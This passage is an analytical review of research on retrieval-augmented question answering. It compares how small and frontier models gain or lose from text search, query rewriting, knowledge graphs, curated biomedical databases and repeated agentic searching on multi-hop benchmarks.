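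The choice of measure can reverse the apparent effect of retrieval. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026), retrieval raised a Llama model's score on Natural Questions from 0.306 to 0.345 on one automatic measure of answer quality but lowered it from 0.439 to 0.329 on another.

Pandey compressed the Qwen models to 4 bits per weight, which may have weakened them. But compression can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B ran at 16 bits and its score on 200 questions still fell from 24.0% to 17.5% with dense retrieval. Pandey tested Llama with the same small corpus but did not run the oracle test on it.

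### Similar models with a fuller corpus

Searching only a 2% sample of Wikipedia severely limited retrieval. The dense retriever found the answer string in its first five passages for 28.2% of the questions in Natural Questions. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2025) reports 68.8% using an older retriever on the full Wikipedia collection.

Other studies found that small models did gain from ordinary retrieval. In *TaSR-RAG* (2026), the average exact-match score of Qwen2.5 7B over seven question sets rose from 16.3% to 21.1%. The 72B version gained more, from 20.6% to 29.7%. In *Relevance to Utility* (2025), small Qwen2.5 models scored 37.2% on HotpotQA with plain retrieved passages. Pandey's 7B model scored only about 23% on known and unknown questions combined in his mixed set, even in the oracle condition.

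*Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports both gains and losses for Qwen3 8B, which read five passages found with BM25.

| Question type | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, bridge | 22.2 | 35.4 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 64.6 | 64.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, compositional | 10.6 | 15.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, bridge | 40.0 | 30.7 |
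| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparison | 56.0 | 47.2 |
| PopQA, single facts | 21.3 | 32.7 |

Retrieval helped on question types where the model scored low without it and mostly hurt where the model already scored high, as Pandey's formula predicts. It raised the average score across all questions from 27.4 to 32.5. Pandey's split is useful for analysing retrieval, even though his figures probably make small models look worse than they are.

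### Training small models to use passages

Pandey extrapolates from his results that reliable use of passages may require more than 7 billion parameters. However, training can help smaller models a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 0.8B to search Wikipedia, read five passages at a time and search again if necessary. Its average exact-match score over seven question sets rose from 9.2% to 35.2% in the best run. The training questions all came from MuSiQue, so the other six sets were new to the model.

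The model attempted each training question five times. A program gave attempt i a reward r_i by comparing its final answer with the reference, then calculated

A_i = (r_i − mean of the five rewards) / standard deviation of the five rewards

Training made attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If all five attempts earn zero, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question. This often happens when a weak model must match the reference answer exactly to earn anything. Partial credit for words shared with the reference gives a nearly correct answer a higher reward than a hopeless one. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results in all three comparisons, even when the team scored the results by exact match.

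Part of the improvement may come from learning to give short answers in the expected form. The team also chose the best version of the model using the same questions they used to report its score. Still, a 26-point gain is too large to dismiss for these reasons. Each full run cost only $120 to $140 in rented computing. *Search-R1* (2025), an earlier system of this kind, reports relative gains of 41% and 20% over ordinary retrieval for two models.

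Another approach is to train the model on examples with distractors. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) describes one such method, InstructRAG, in which a model explains how the correct answer follows from a noisy set of documents and then trains on those explanations. For questions about research papers, *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that further training helped small models handle partly irrelevant text, but that the quality of their reasoning still depended on their size.

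A small model may not benefit from retrieval even when it has a good specialist corpus. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs a small model on the device. The corpus held a relevant passage for 96.5% of queries, yet adding retrieval slightly lowered the overall quality of the answers. The developers think the model underused good passages, although they can't rule out that the guidelines in the corpus contained little useful information for many of the questions. When the model did receive the right passage, it could replace a vague answer with a specific one that was safe to act on.

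### Reasoning with facts in the weights and in the prompt

A model that has stored two facts in its weights can't necessarily combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested models that could say who someone's closest friend was and when that friend was born. Even with 97% accuracy on single facts, the models failed when asked directly for the birth date of someone's closest friend. Training on questions that combine facts helped them answer new questions about the same people, but not about people who had never appeared in such questions.

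*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. Every model recalled single birth years at least 99% of the time, but only those with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% on two-hop questions. Both studies required the models to answer immediately. A model that first writes down the linking person turns the problem into two single-fact questions. So a model trained on the K-17 paper and a table of boiling points might recall each fact separately and still need to write "anisole" before it could answer.

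Facts in the prompt are easier to combine if the prompt contains little else. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models could link two premises but tended to guess at random when distracting premises were added. A tiny model trained on such problems guessed for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy, which is evidence that models can learn to ignore distractors.

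Invented facts can be used to test whether models can reason about what they have only just read. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with fictitious ones. Each model answered the same 12 questions about the real and invented versions. Llama 3.1 8B, which Pandey also tested, scored 78.3% on the real texts and 76.9% on the invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% and 92.3%.

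An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore usually answer from a single document that contains what it needs, even when the facts are new to it. Unfamiliar facts lowered scores more on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the invented details, where the nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Repeating the real answer from memory explained at most 3.2% of any model's errors. In the three models whose results the paper shows in detail, accuracy was lowest when about half of the details were invented, perhaps because the remaining familiar names led the models to recall conflicting facts.

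Applying a whole new body of rules is harder than answering questions about a short article. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models documents such as the laws of a fictional country and asked them to decide cases. GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, 23.7%, and the tasks were almost impossible without the documents. The grading was strict, because each task had an average of 16.6 criteria and a solution had to meet all of them. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve only about 25% of tasks. The models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

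*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to retrieval. They built two collections of over 6,000 documents with the same structure, one about real people and places and the other with every name replaced, and wrote 1,200 matching multi-hop questions for each. Models answering from memory scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and close to zero on the renamed ones. When the prompt contained all the needed documents and some distractors, they did at least as well on the renamed questions as on the real ones.

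A single search widened the gap between the two worlds by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating searches with written reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points compared with answering from memory. The retriever consistently found fewer of the needed documents in the renamed world, although the sentences differed only in their names. It used a language model to index the documents, and that model may have handled unfamiliar names less well. Names of new compounds, such as K-17, could cause the same problem in a chemistry corpus, even if the answering model could easily understand the right paper.

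## Questions built from recent research papers: text search and knowledge graphs

SynthWorlds used invented names to stop models answering from memory. Questions built from research papers can do this without invented names if the papers appeared after the models' training data ends. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such papers to build HybridRAG-Bench, a set of 2,869 questions on AI (specifically reinforcement learning), governance and policy, and bioinformatics.

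A single text search raised the scores of DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model tested, by 14 to 18 points on single-hop questions. On the hardest multi-hop questions, it raised scores by four points in AI, left them unchanged in governance, and lowered them by six in biology, even though the corpus contained the source papers for every question. Adding facts from a knowledge graph helped on these questions, but the benchmark probably inflates that benefit because the questions came from the same graph.

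### Why the papers had to be recent

Lin and colleagues first tested how much newer training data helps on an existing question set. They gave three Qwen models, without retrieval, questions written in March 2024 about films and sports. Qwen2 72B, whose training data ends in June 2023, answered 16% of the sports questions correctly. Qwen3 32B, whose data runs to mid-2024, answered 33% correctly, despite being less than half the size. On sports facts that change quickly, the two models scored 4% and 27%, respectively.

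They argue that better general ability can't explain this, because Qwen3's rating in a public ranking of chatbots was only 6.7% higher. But percentage differences mean little for ratings of this kind. On the usual scale, the 84-point difference implies that people would prefer the newer model's answer about 62% of the time, which is a real improvement. The fast-changing facts are better evidence, because a model can't work out a recent result by reasoning.

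HybridRAG-Bench uses papers dated after the models' published training cut-offs, but DeepSeek still answered 31% to 34% of single-hop questions without retrieval. Recent papers restate a lot of older knowledge, as do the introductions used in the chemistry benchmark, and some answers are easy to guess. Leaked papers in the training data are probably not the main reason. Qwen3-VL has the latest cut-off of the seven models tested, yet its closed-book scores were below DeepSeek's in all three fields.

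### From papers to questions

A program called EvoKG built a separate graph for each field. A language model extracted entities, such as methods, datasets and policies, and the relations between them from the papers. EvoKG then compared each new entity's name, type and description with those of entities already in the graph. It merged close matches, so that an abbreviation and a full name could share one node. It also kept a pointer to the text each relation came from.

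To write a question, the team sampled a path through the graph and gave a language model the path and its supporting text. A path might run from a training method to the dataset used to test it, then to the university that made the dataset. The question would ask for the university without naming the dataset, the bridge entity. "Difficult" multi-hop questions pass through entities with many connections, such as a dataset that hundreds of papers use, so there are many wrong links to follow.

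There are four other types of question. Single-hop questions ask about one relation, and some add a condition such as a year. Open-ended questions ask for a short explanation. Counterfactual questions change one element of a path, for example by swapping one method for another, and ask how the outcome would differ.

A language model removed questions that the evidence couldn't answer. Three people then checked 300 of the remaining questions and judged 96% answerable and 92% of the reference answers correct. They also confirmed that the multi-hop questions in the sample needed several steps, though those steps may not need several documents. Each link in the chemistry benchmark, which was also built from a graph, came from a different text, but Lin and colleagues describe no such rule.

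### Scores by question type

The seven answering models ranged in size from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters. The others were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 nano. The table shows DeepSeek's percentage scores when it answered closed-book, with passages from one dense search of the papers, and with those passages plus graph facts about the entities named in the question.

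| Question type | AI, closed-book | AI, text | AI, text and graph | Biology, closed-book | Biology, text | Biology, text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 30.7 | 48.3 | 59.8 | 33.6 | 50.6 | 64.2 |
| Single-hop with a condition | 38.9 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 37.7 | 69.4 | 74.1 |
| Multi-hop | 26.1 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 25.6 | 32.9 | 43.1 |
| Multi-hop, difficult | 23.4 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 26.4 | 19.9 | 38.0 |
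| Counterfactual | 78.3 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 20.3 |
| Open-ended | 60.4 | 70.9 | 86.2 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 80.0 |

The governance questions show a similar pattern. With text alone, DeepSeek scored 47.7% on single-hop, 41.3% on multi-hop and 25.3% on difficult multi-hop questions. With graph facts added, it scored 62.8%, 43.6% and 32.8%.

Text search helped most on single-hop questions with a condition, where it added about 30 points in every field. The condition probably gives the retriever more to match. Multi-hop questions give it less to match because they leave out the bridge entity's name.

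The answering model seems to have mattered less than the search. When counterfactual questions are excluded, DeepSeek answered 47.8% of the AI questions correctly with text passages and Llama 3.1 8B answered 43.6%, although DeepSeek has more than 80 times as many parameters. Qwen2.5 72B beat both with 50.7%. All three probably lacked the same passages, but the study had no oracle condition to confirm this.

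### What the counterfactual questions test

DeepSeek answered counterfactual questions far better from memory than with any simple form of retrieval. The reference answers are cautious judgements about what would probably change, so a model can often answer from general knowledge of the field and sensible reasoning, without having read the paper.

Lin and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that graph facts often led models to reply "I don't know". The papers report what happened, so their text and a few graph facts usually don't cover what would have happened otherwise. A model that treats the supplied evidence as its only permitted source will then decline to answer.

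Most of the drop in the AI set came from adding retrieved text, which cut DeepSeek's score from 78.3% to 16.4%. Adding graph facts lowered it further, to 9.2%. But HippoRAG 2, which also retrieves text from the papers but uses a graph to organise its search, scored 94.7% on the same questions with the same model. The difference may come from the instructions each system gives the model about using its own knowledge.

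These questions distort the overall averages. In governance, where they make up 18% of the set, text retrieval appears to lower DeepSeek's score from 43.6% to 41.8%. Without these questions, retrieval raises the score from 34.4% to 48.4%.

### Why one search misses the second document

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*, give an example of where a single search fails. A MuSiQue question asks in which region John Phan was born, and identifies the country only as that of the mobile phone operator S-Fone. Phan was born in Da Nang, in Vietnam's South Central Coast region.

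A search with the whole question can easily find the passages on Phan and S-Fone, because the question names both. But the answer is in a passage that describes the South Central Coast as Da Nang and seven other provinces. Like the entry on anisole in the K-17 example, this passage has too little in common with the question to stand out.

A dense retriever has the same problem. It computes the question's vector before the system has read any passages, so the vector can't reflect the fact that Phan was born in Da Nang. A reranker doesn't solve this either, because it compares each candidate with the same incomplete question. Retrieving more passages helps only if the right one ranks just below the cut-off, and in a large corpus thousands of equally good matches may rank above it.

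For the difficult questions in HybridRAG-Bench, even a search that names the bridge entity will return many passages about it, most of them on the wrong relation.

### Splitting a question without losing the name

The natural remedy is to split the question into sub-questions and search for each one, but a model that writes them all in advance has to use a placeholder for the bridge entity, which hasn't been found yet. In the example, the second sub-question became "In which region of S-Fone is this place located?" The search returned the passage on S-Fone, which says the company began in Ho Chi Minh City, and the system gave that city as its answer. Zhu and colleagues call this problem "lost-in-retrieval".

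The ChainRAG system works through the sub-questions in order. After it searches for and answers the first, it checks whether the next contains a word such as "this" or "it". If so, a language model rewrites that sub-question using the earlier answer. In this example, the second sub-question became in which region of S-Fone Da Nang, Vietnam is located. The wording is still muddled, since S-Fone is a company, but it includes the name needed for retrieval, and the search found the right passage.

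The table shows recall in the first two results, the share of needed passages that the search found there.

| Query | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | 55.5% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Second, as first written | 40.9% | 49.9% | 49.2% |
| Second, rewritten | 58.8% | 54.3% | 61.8% |

On MuSiQue, rewriting more than made up the gap between the two sub-questions and also improved the answers. With GPT-4o mini, removing it lowered ChainRAG's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 50.5 to 38.2. The loss was only 2.9 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, where many questions split into two independent parts. Splitting without rewriting can even make answers worse. In an otherwise ordinary RAG system using another language model, GLM-4-Plus, it cut the MuSiQue score from 37.9 to 30.3.

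ChainRAG also uses a simple graph that links sentences that mention the same entity, have similar meanings or stand close together. Removing this graph lowered the MuSiQue score by 2.6 or 7.7 points, depending on how the system composed its final answer. Removing the rewriting, which names the bridge entity, lowered it more, by 12.4 or 11.3 points.

These searches were much easier than searching the scientific literature because each question came with its own documents, averaging about 11,000 words for MuSiQue. ChainRAG can also build on a wrong first answer, as another system did with the publisher of *The North Star*. It recognises entities with a small general-purpose program, which could easily miss a compound called K-17. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ChainRAG needs further testing in specialist fields.

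### What a graph adds and what it costs

A knowledge graph can replace the second search with a lookup. If a chemistry graph links K-17 to anisole by "crystallised from" and anisole to 154 °C by "boiling point", a program can follow both links without matching the question's words to a passage about anisole. This works only if the graph contains both links and uses a single node for all of anisole's names.

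The simplest graph method in HybridRAG-Bench supplies only the facts one link away from the entities in the question. These facts can reveal the bridge entity, but the next link must come from the text or the model's memory. Accordingly, the method helped more on single-hop questions, where the added fact may be the answer, than on ordinary multi-hop ones. On questions about AI, the gains were 11.5 points for single-hop and 3.5 for multi-hop.

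Graph facts seem to have helped most on the difficult biology questions, where adding them to the text raised DeepSeek's score from 19.9% to 38.0%, or about 25 more correct answers out of 139. Some of this gain only made up for the harm done by the text, since the model scored 26.4% from memory. With graph facts alone it scored 27.4%, so the two sources worked much better together than separately.

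Systems that follow longer paths did better still. EvoReasoner, which works through a series of subgoals using both the graph and the text, scored between 59.6% and 63.1% on difficult questions in the three fields. But its performance depends more on the model's ability. Its overall score on the AI questions was 75.7% with DeepSeek and 55.7% with Llama 3.1 8B.

Building a graph is expensive because a language model must process the whole corpus, whereas an ordinary index needs only a small encoder. Lin and colleagues found that the cost grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The language model also misses some facts. In a separate test on 106 documents, EvoKG captured 71% of the facts that people had listed, and the graph builder in the widely used GraphRAG system captured 47%.

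### Questions drawn from the same graph

HybridRAG-Bench doesn't measure this weakness, because every question follows a path that EvoKG had already extracted. Questions written by a researcher who had read the papers would sometimes need facts that the graph lacks. If EvoKG had an independent 71% chance of capturing each fact, its graph would hold both links for only about half of such two-hop questions, and all three links for about 36% of three-hop ones. A system could recover some of the missing links only by also searching the text.

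*Temporal Reasoning with Large Language Models Augmented by Evolving Knowledge Graphs* (2025), which introduced both EvoKG and the leading method, EvoReasoner, also shares several authors with the benchmark. It reports that updating a graph with EvoKG raised the accuracy of EvoReasoner and similar methods by 2 to 8 points, so these methods clearly benefit from having the right facts in graph form.

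GraphRAG and LightRAG provide a fairer comparison because they build their own graphs from the papers. With DeepSeek, they scored 70.9% and 70.3% on the AI questions, compared with 43.7% for plain text search and 75.7% for EvoReasoner. Across seven models and three fields, EvoReasoner came first in 14 of 21 cases, and either GraphRAG or LightRAG came first in the other seven. Using the benchmark's own graph may have given EvoReasoner a small advantage, but that can't explain most of the gap between graph methods and plain search.

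The counterfactual questions can't explain GraphRAG's lead either. Even if GraphRAG had answered all of them correctly, it would still have scored 66.5% on the remaining AI questions, about 19 points more than plain search. Some of that lead may come from giving the model more text or better instructions rather than from the graph. The benchmark didn't test plain search followed by ChainRAG's rewriting, which would have been a useful comparison because it also supplies the missing name.

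### Graphs with errors and missing links

Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, examined the errors language models make when they extract a graph. Some errors leave out information. A graph may link the iPhone 13 to its A15 chip and Apple to Cupertino but lack the link between the chip and Apple, which stops a search from following the chain. It may also record that Elon Musk founded SpaceX but omit the year. Other errors add false information, which can send a search in the wrong direction. In one example, a report had not found a link between a drug and strokes, but the graph recorded one.

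Their system, CS-RAG, uses the graph only when it points clearly to an answer. It divides a question into single relations with blanks to fill, finds candidate links for each blank, and converts their relevance scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. It then calculates

N = 1 / Σ p²

N is the effective number of candidates. Two equally likely candidates give N = 2, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.2. If N is above a set limit, CS-RAG searches the text instead of relying on the graph for that step.

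The next table shows F1 scores on 1,000 HotpotQA questions when different language models built the graph. GPT-4o mini wrote CS-RAG's answers throughout. The last column gives the share of steps in which CS-RAG relied on the graph.

| Model that built the graph | HippoRAG 2 | CS-RAG | Steps CS-RAG took from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.8 | 66.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 14B | 46.5 | 68.0 | 39% |
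| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.6 | 68.9 | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.7 | 69.8 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.2 | 70.6 | 60% |

HippoRAG 2 depended heavily on the quality of its graph. CS-RAG hardly did, mainly because it could avoid using a bad graph. With the weakest graph builder, CS-RAG took only about one step in six from the graph and still scored higher than HippoRAG 2 did with the best builder.

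Relying on the graph less often also improved accuracy on two of the three question sets, though searching took longer. On MuSiQue, CS-RAG scored 47.9 when a strict limit let it take 26% of steps from the graph, and 35.2 when a loose limit let it take 81%. Searching took 8.8 seconds per question with the strict limit and 3.3 with the loose one. On HotpotQA, CS-RAG scored 72.1 with the strict limit and 62.4 with the loose one. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a moderate limit worked best.

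The text search had an advantage it would lose in practice, because it searched only the candidate passages that came with each question, while the graph combined material from all the questions. CS-RAG could keep seven of HotpotQA's usual ten paragraphs for a single step. In a corpus of thousands of papers, falling back on text would again make it hard to find the right passage, although CS-RAG's division into separate relations should help.

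### Curated databases in BioThings Explorer

Some fields already have graphs that people have checked. BioThings Explorer (Callaghan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) queries many biomedical databases and returns the results as a single graph. In *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*, Joy and Su (2025) used it to search 61 sources for links between drugs, genes, diseases and other entities. Their program turned each link into a short sentence, such as "drug X inhibits gene Y", and added the sentences to the prompt.

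The questions come from DrugMechDB, a separate collection in which experts trace how a drug acts on a disease. The largest gains came on 798 questions that name a drug and a disease and ask which gene plays the main part in the treatment. Retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.8%, above GPT-4o's 69.8% without retrieval. GPT-4o rose to 78.6% with retrieval. Retrieval corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's answers and 119 of GPT-4o's but, judging by the totals, made about 50 of each model's correct answers wrong.

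These two-link questions avoid the problem of the unnamed bridge because they name both the drug and the disease and ask for the gene that connects them. The system can look up the genes linked to each, and a gene on both lists is a strong candidate. This approach wouldn't work for the K-17 question, which gives only one end of its chain.

Gains were smaller in absolute terms on the other two sets. On 201 questions about which biochemical a drug affects, the number of GPT-4o answers that closely matched the reference rose from 30 to 53. On 842 questions that ask for a drug to treat a disease through a given biological process, the number rose from 129 to 144. Several drugs may correctly answer one of these treatment questions, but each question has only one reference answer, so these scores probably understate how often the models were right.

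The two sets of questions also needed different amounts of evidence, so no single value of k would have suited both. The best 10% of the retrieved sentences preserved most of the gain on the biochemical questions, but removing more than 40% of the sentences erased the gain on the drug questions.

Joy and Su also made retrieval easier by labelling the entities in each question with their database identifiers, which avoids the confusion over multiple names that hampers chemistry searches. The databases have little on some subjects, such as the microbiome, and errors in them can pass into the prompt. The curated facts helped GPT-4o on these questions, but the study did not compare them with text retrieved from PubMed, so it does not show that they helped more than good passages would have.

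## Frontier models that search repeatedly

Joy and Su's database search worked well on gene questions partly because each question named both ends of its chain. When a question leaves out the bridge entity, a model usually has to search, read what it finds and search again. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this using CortexBench, 917 questions that each draw on two documents from different subjects. On bridge questions, GPT-5.4 scored 47.2% closed-book, 58.4% with one search, 60.9% with up to three searches and 96.1% with the right documents in its prompt.

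Most of the gap between the last two scores seems to come from searches that missed the documents, even though the collection was small and always contained them.

### The search loop

In a search loop, the model decides at each step whether to look for more text or to answer. *SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a simple version that uses an offline copy of Wikipedia. The model can run a search that returns titles and short extracts, open a passage or a whole article, or submit its answer. A program carries out each request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, for up to 20 rounds.

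Qwen3.5 9B averaged 3.4 searches per question on 2WikiMultihopQA and 8.8 on MuSiQue, where it submitted an answer to only 73% of questions. It probably ran out of search rounds on most of the others. GPT-5.4 scored 90.3% on 300 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA but 58.3% on 300 from MuSiQue, so even a frontier model that can search all of Wikipedia can miss many questions written from it. Some of MuSiQue's older reference answers may also not match a 2026 copy of Wikipedia. Xiong and Zhang didn't test the models without search, so their scores don't show how much searching helped.

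CortexBench allows much less searching. For each search, the model writes a list of keywords and a short summary of what it wants. BM25 scores the keywords, a dense retriever scores the summary, and the system gives the two scores equal weight. The model can search up to three times and receives at most five chunks of up to 512 tokens per search. It can't open the rest of a document.

### Questions that cross subjects

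Gan and colleagues kept the 15 million pages that a small model rated highest for quality from a crawl of Chinese web pages. They sorted these into 403 subjects, such as optics or finance, and linked subjects that share keywords. To make a question, a program picked a keyword found in two subjects and looked for a pair of documents, one from each subject, that mention related things. GPT-5.4 then wrote a question that requires both documents to answer.

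There are 320 bridge questions and 597 comparison questions. About a tenth contain a deliberate factual error, and a model gets these right only if it points out the error.

Each question has its own pool of 6,000 documents, with 1,500 from each of its two subjects and 1,500 from each of two random subjects. The pool always includes both source documents, so a wrong answer must come from the search or the model. The full collection has 15 million documents, about 2,500 times as many.

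The benchmark's 917 questions all came from 42 keywords, so they are less varied than their number suggests. GPT-5.4 both wrote the questions and graded the answers, which could bias the scores in its favour.

### Scores with none, one and several searches

The table shows percentage scores. "Several" means up to three searches.

| Model | Bridge, closed-book | One search | Several | Right documents | Comparison, closed-book | One search | Several | Right documents |
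|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 58.4 | 60.9 | 96.1 | 32.3 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 94.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.3 | 50.9 | 62.5 | 91.9 | 31.7 | 41.0 | 57.1 | 95.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.7 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 84.0 | 25.0 | 41.9 | 41.0 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.9 | 38.1 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 28.6 | 31.3 | 50.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1 | 65.7 | 52.5 | 82.5 | 24.3 | 54.1 | 40.4 | 65.6 |
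| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.9 | 44.0 | 54.1 | 90.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 | 49.1 | 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 52.2 | 94.8 | 22.6 | 28.8 | 47.2 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.6 | 26.9 | 33.8 | 77.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 28.1 | 73.4 |

One search added between 0.3 and 37.6 points to models' closed-book scores on bridge questions. Gan and colleagues measure the gains from several searches against the one-search scores, so these gains are easy to misread as improvements over the closed-book scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.0% with several searches, which is 24.9 points above its one-search score and 32.1 above its closed-book score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.2 points lower with several searches than with one, but still 24.4 points above its closed-book score.

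Averaged over the eight models, one search closed about a quarter of the gap between the closed-book and oracle scores on bridge questions, and several searches closed 40%. Retrieval closed much more of the gap on the rare medical cases, where a single report held the whole answer.

Retrieval also helped more with facts that models were less likely to know. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8% closed-book on questions from pages whose content doesn't go out of date, such as tutorials, and 32.7% on questions from time-sensitive pages. When it could search several times, it scored 55.5% and 53.9%.

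### How often the searches found the documents

Gan and colleagues counted a hit when the retrieved chunks included any part of either source document. This test is lenient, because a bridge question needs both documents and the retrieved chunk might not contain the relevant passage.

The calculation from the rare medical cases, which assumes oracle accuracy on every hit and closed-book accuracy on every miss, predicts that a model with hit rate h will score

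h × oracle score + (1 − h) × closed-book score

The table compares this prediction with the actual scores on bridge questions.

| Model | Hit rate, one search | Hit rate, several | Predicted score, several | Actual score, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4% | 28.6% | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.6% | 40.8% | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 41.1% | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.5% | 55.0% | 58.0 | 63.0 |
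| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 14.1% | 35.8 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.1% | 31.6% | 49.6 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.7% | 31.4% | 50.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% | 27.9% | 40.8 | 33.8 |

For six of the eight models, the prediction is within about five points of the actual score. Failure to find the documents could therefore explain nearly all of the gap that remained after several searches. For GPT-5.4, it accounts for 34.9 points of the 35.2-point gap.

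The calculation treats one document as being as good as two, which makes the prediction too high, and assumes that the rest of the pool was useless, which makes it too low. The first error seems to matter more on comparison questions, because a model can't compare two things properly after reading about only one. On these questions, the same formula predicts 56.9% for GPT-5.4 and 63.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, five or six points above their actual scores.

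GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, is the clearest example of a model failing to use what it retrieved. Its single search found a source document more often than any other model's except Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its score rose by only 0.3 points.

The fall in Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is weak evidence that extra searches do harm. Gan and colleagues suggest that the model's later searches brought in distracting text. But the hit rate also fell, from 38.4% to 14.1%, and distractors can't lower it because the hit rate for several searches is cumulative. The model may have worded its first query differently in the two runs, but a fault in one run or in the counting seems more likely. The one-search results are also inconsistent. They imply an overall score of 58% when split by question type, but 50% when split by how closely the two subjects are related.

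### Changing the retriever and keeping the agent

CortexBench has only one retriever, so it can't show how much a better one would help. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving the same models the same questions and documents but different retrievers.

The questions come from BrowseComp, which OpenAI designed to have short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. A typical question gives several clues about an unnamed person or thing. Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model, which searched the web for pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. The team kept the 830 questions whose evidence was complete, averaging 6.1 supporting documents each. To make the search difficult, they added pages that Google returned for parts of the questions,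 bringing the collection to 100,195 documents.

The next table compares BM25 with an 8-billion-parameter dense retriever. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. "Evidence found" is the share of supporting documents that any of the model's searches returned.

| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, dense | Evidence found, BM25 | Evidence found, dense | Searches per question, dense |
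|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 52.6% | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 0.9 |

Replacing the retriever added 14 points for GPT-5 and 21 for GPT-4.1, and both models needed slightly fewer searches. Nothing else changed, so these gains come from retrieval alone. When GPT-4.1 received all the supporting documents in its prompt, it answered 93.5% correctly. Letting it open whole documents raised its score with the dense retriever from 35.4% to 43.6%, so some of its remaining shortfall came from cutting documents off at 512 tokens.

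GPT-5 found far more of the supporting documents by searching repeatedly than a single search for the full question did. The dense retriever placed 47.7% of them in its top 100 results for that single search. GPT-5's searches with this retriever returned at most about 109 results per question, counting repeats, but included 79.0% of the supporting documents. The gap was larger with BM25, which found 4.7% in its top 100 and 61.7% over GPT-5's searches. GPT-5 gained from writing better queries as it learned more, not just from seeing more documents.

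A model can fail because it searches too little, even if its retriever is adequate and it reads well. Qwen3 32B scored 83.3% with the supporting documents but only 10.4% with the dense retriever, because it searched less than once per question on average. The open model gpt-oss-120B behaved similarly at its low reasoning setting, where it searched 2.2 times and scored 24.9%. At its high setting, it searched 18.4 times and scored 42.9%.

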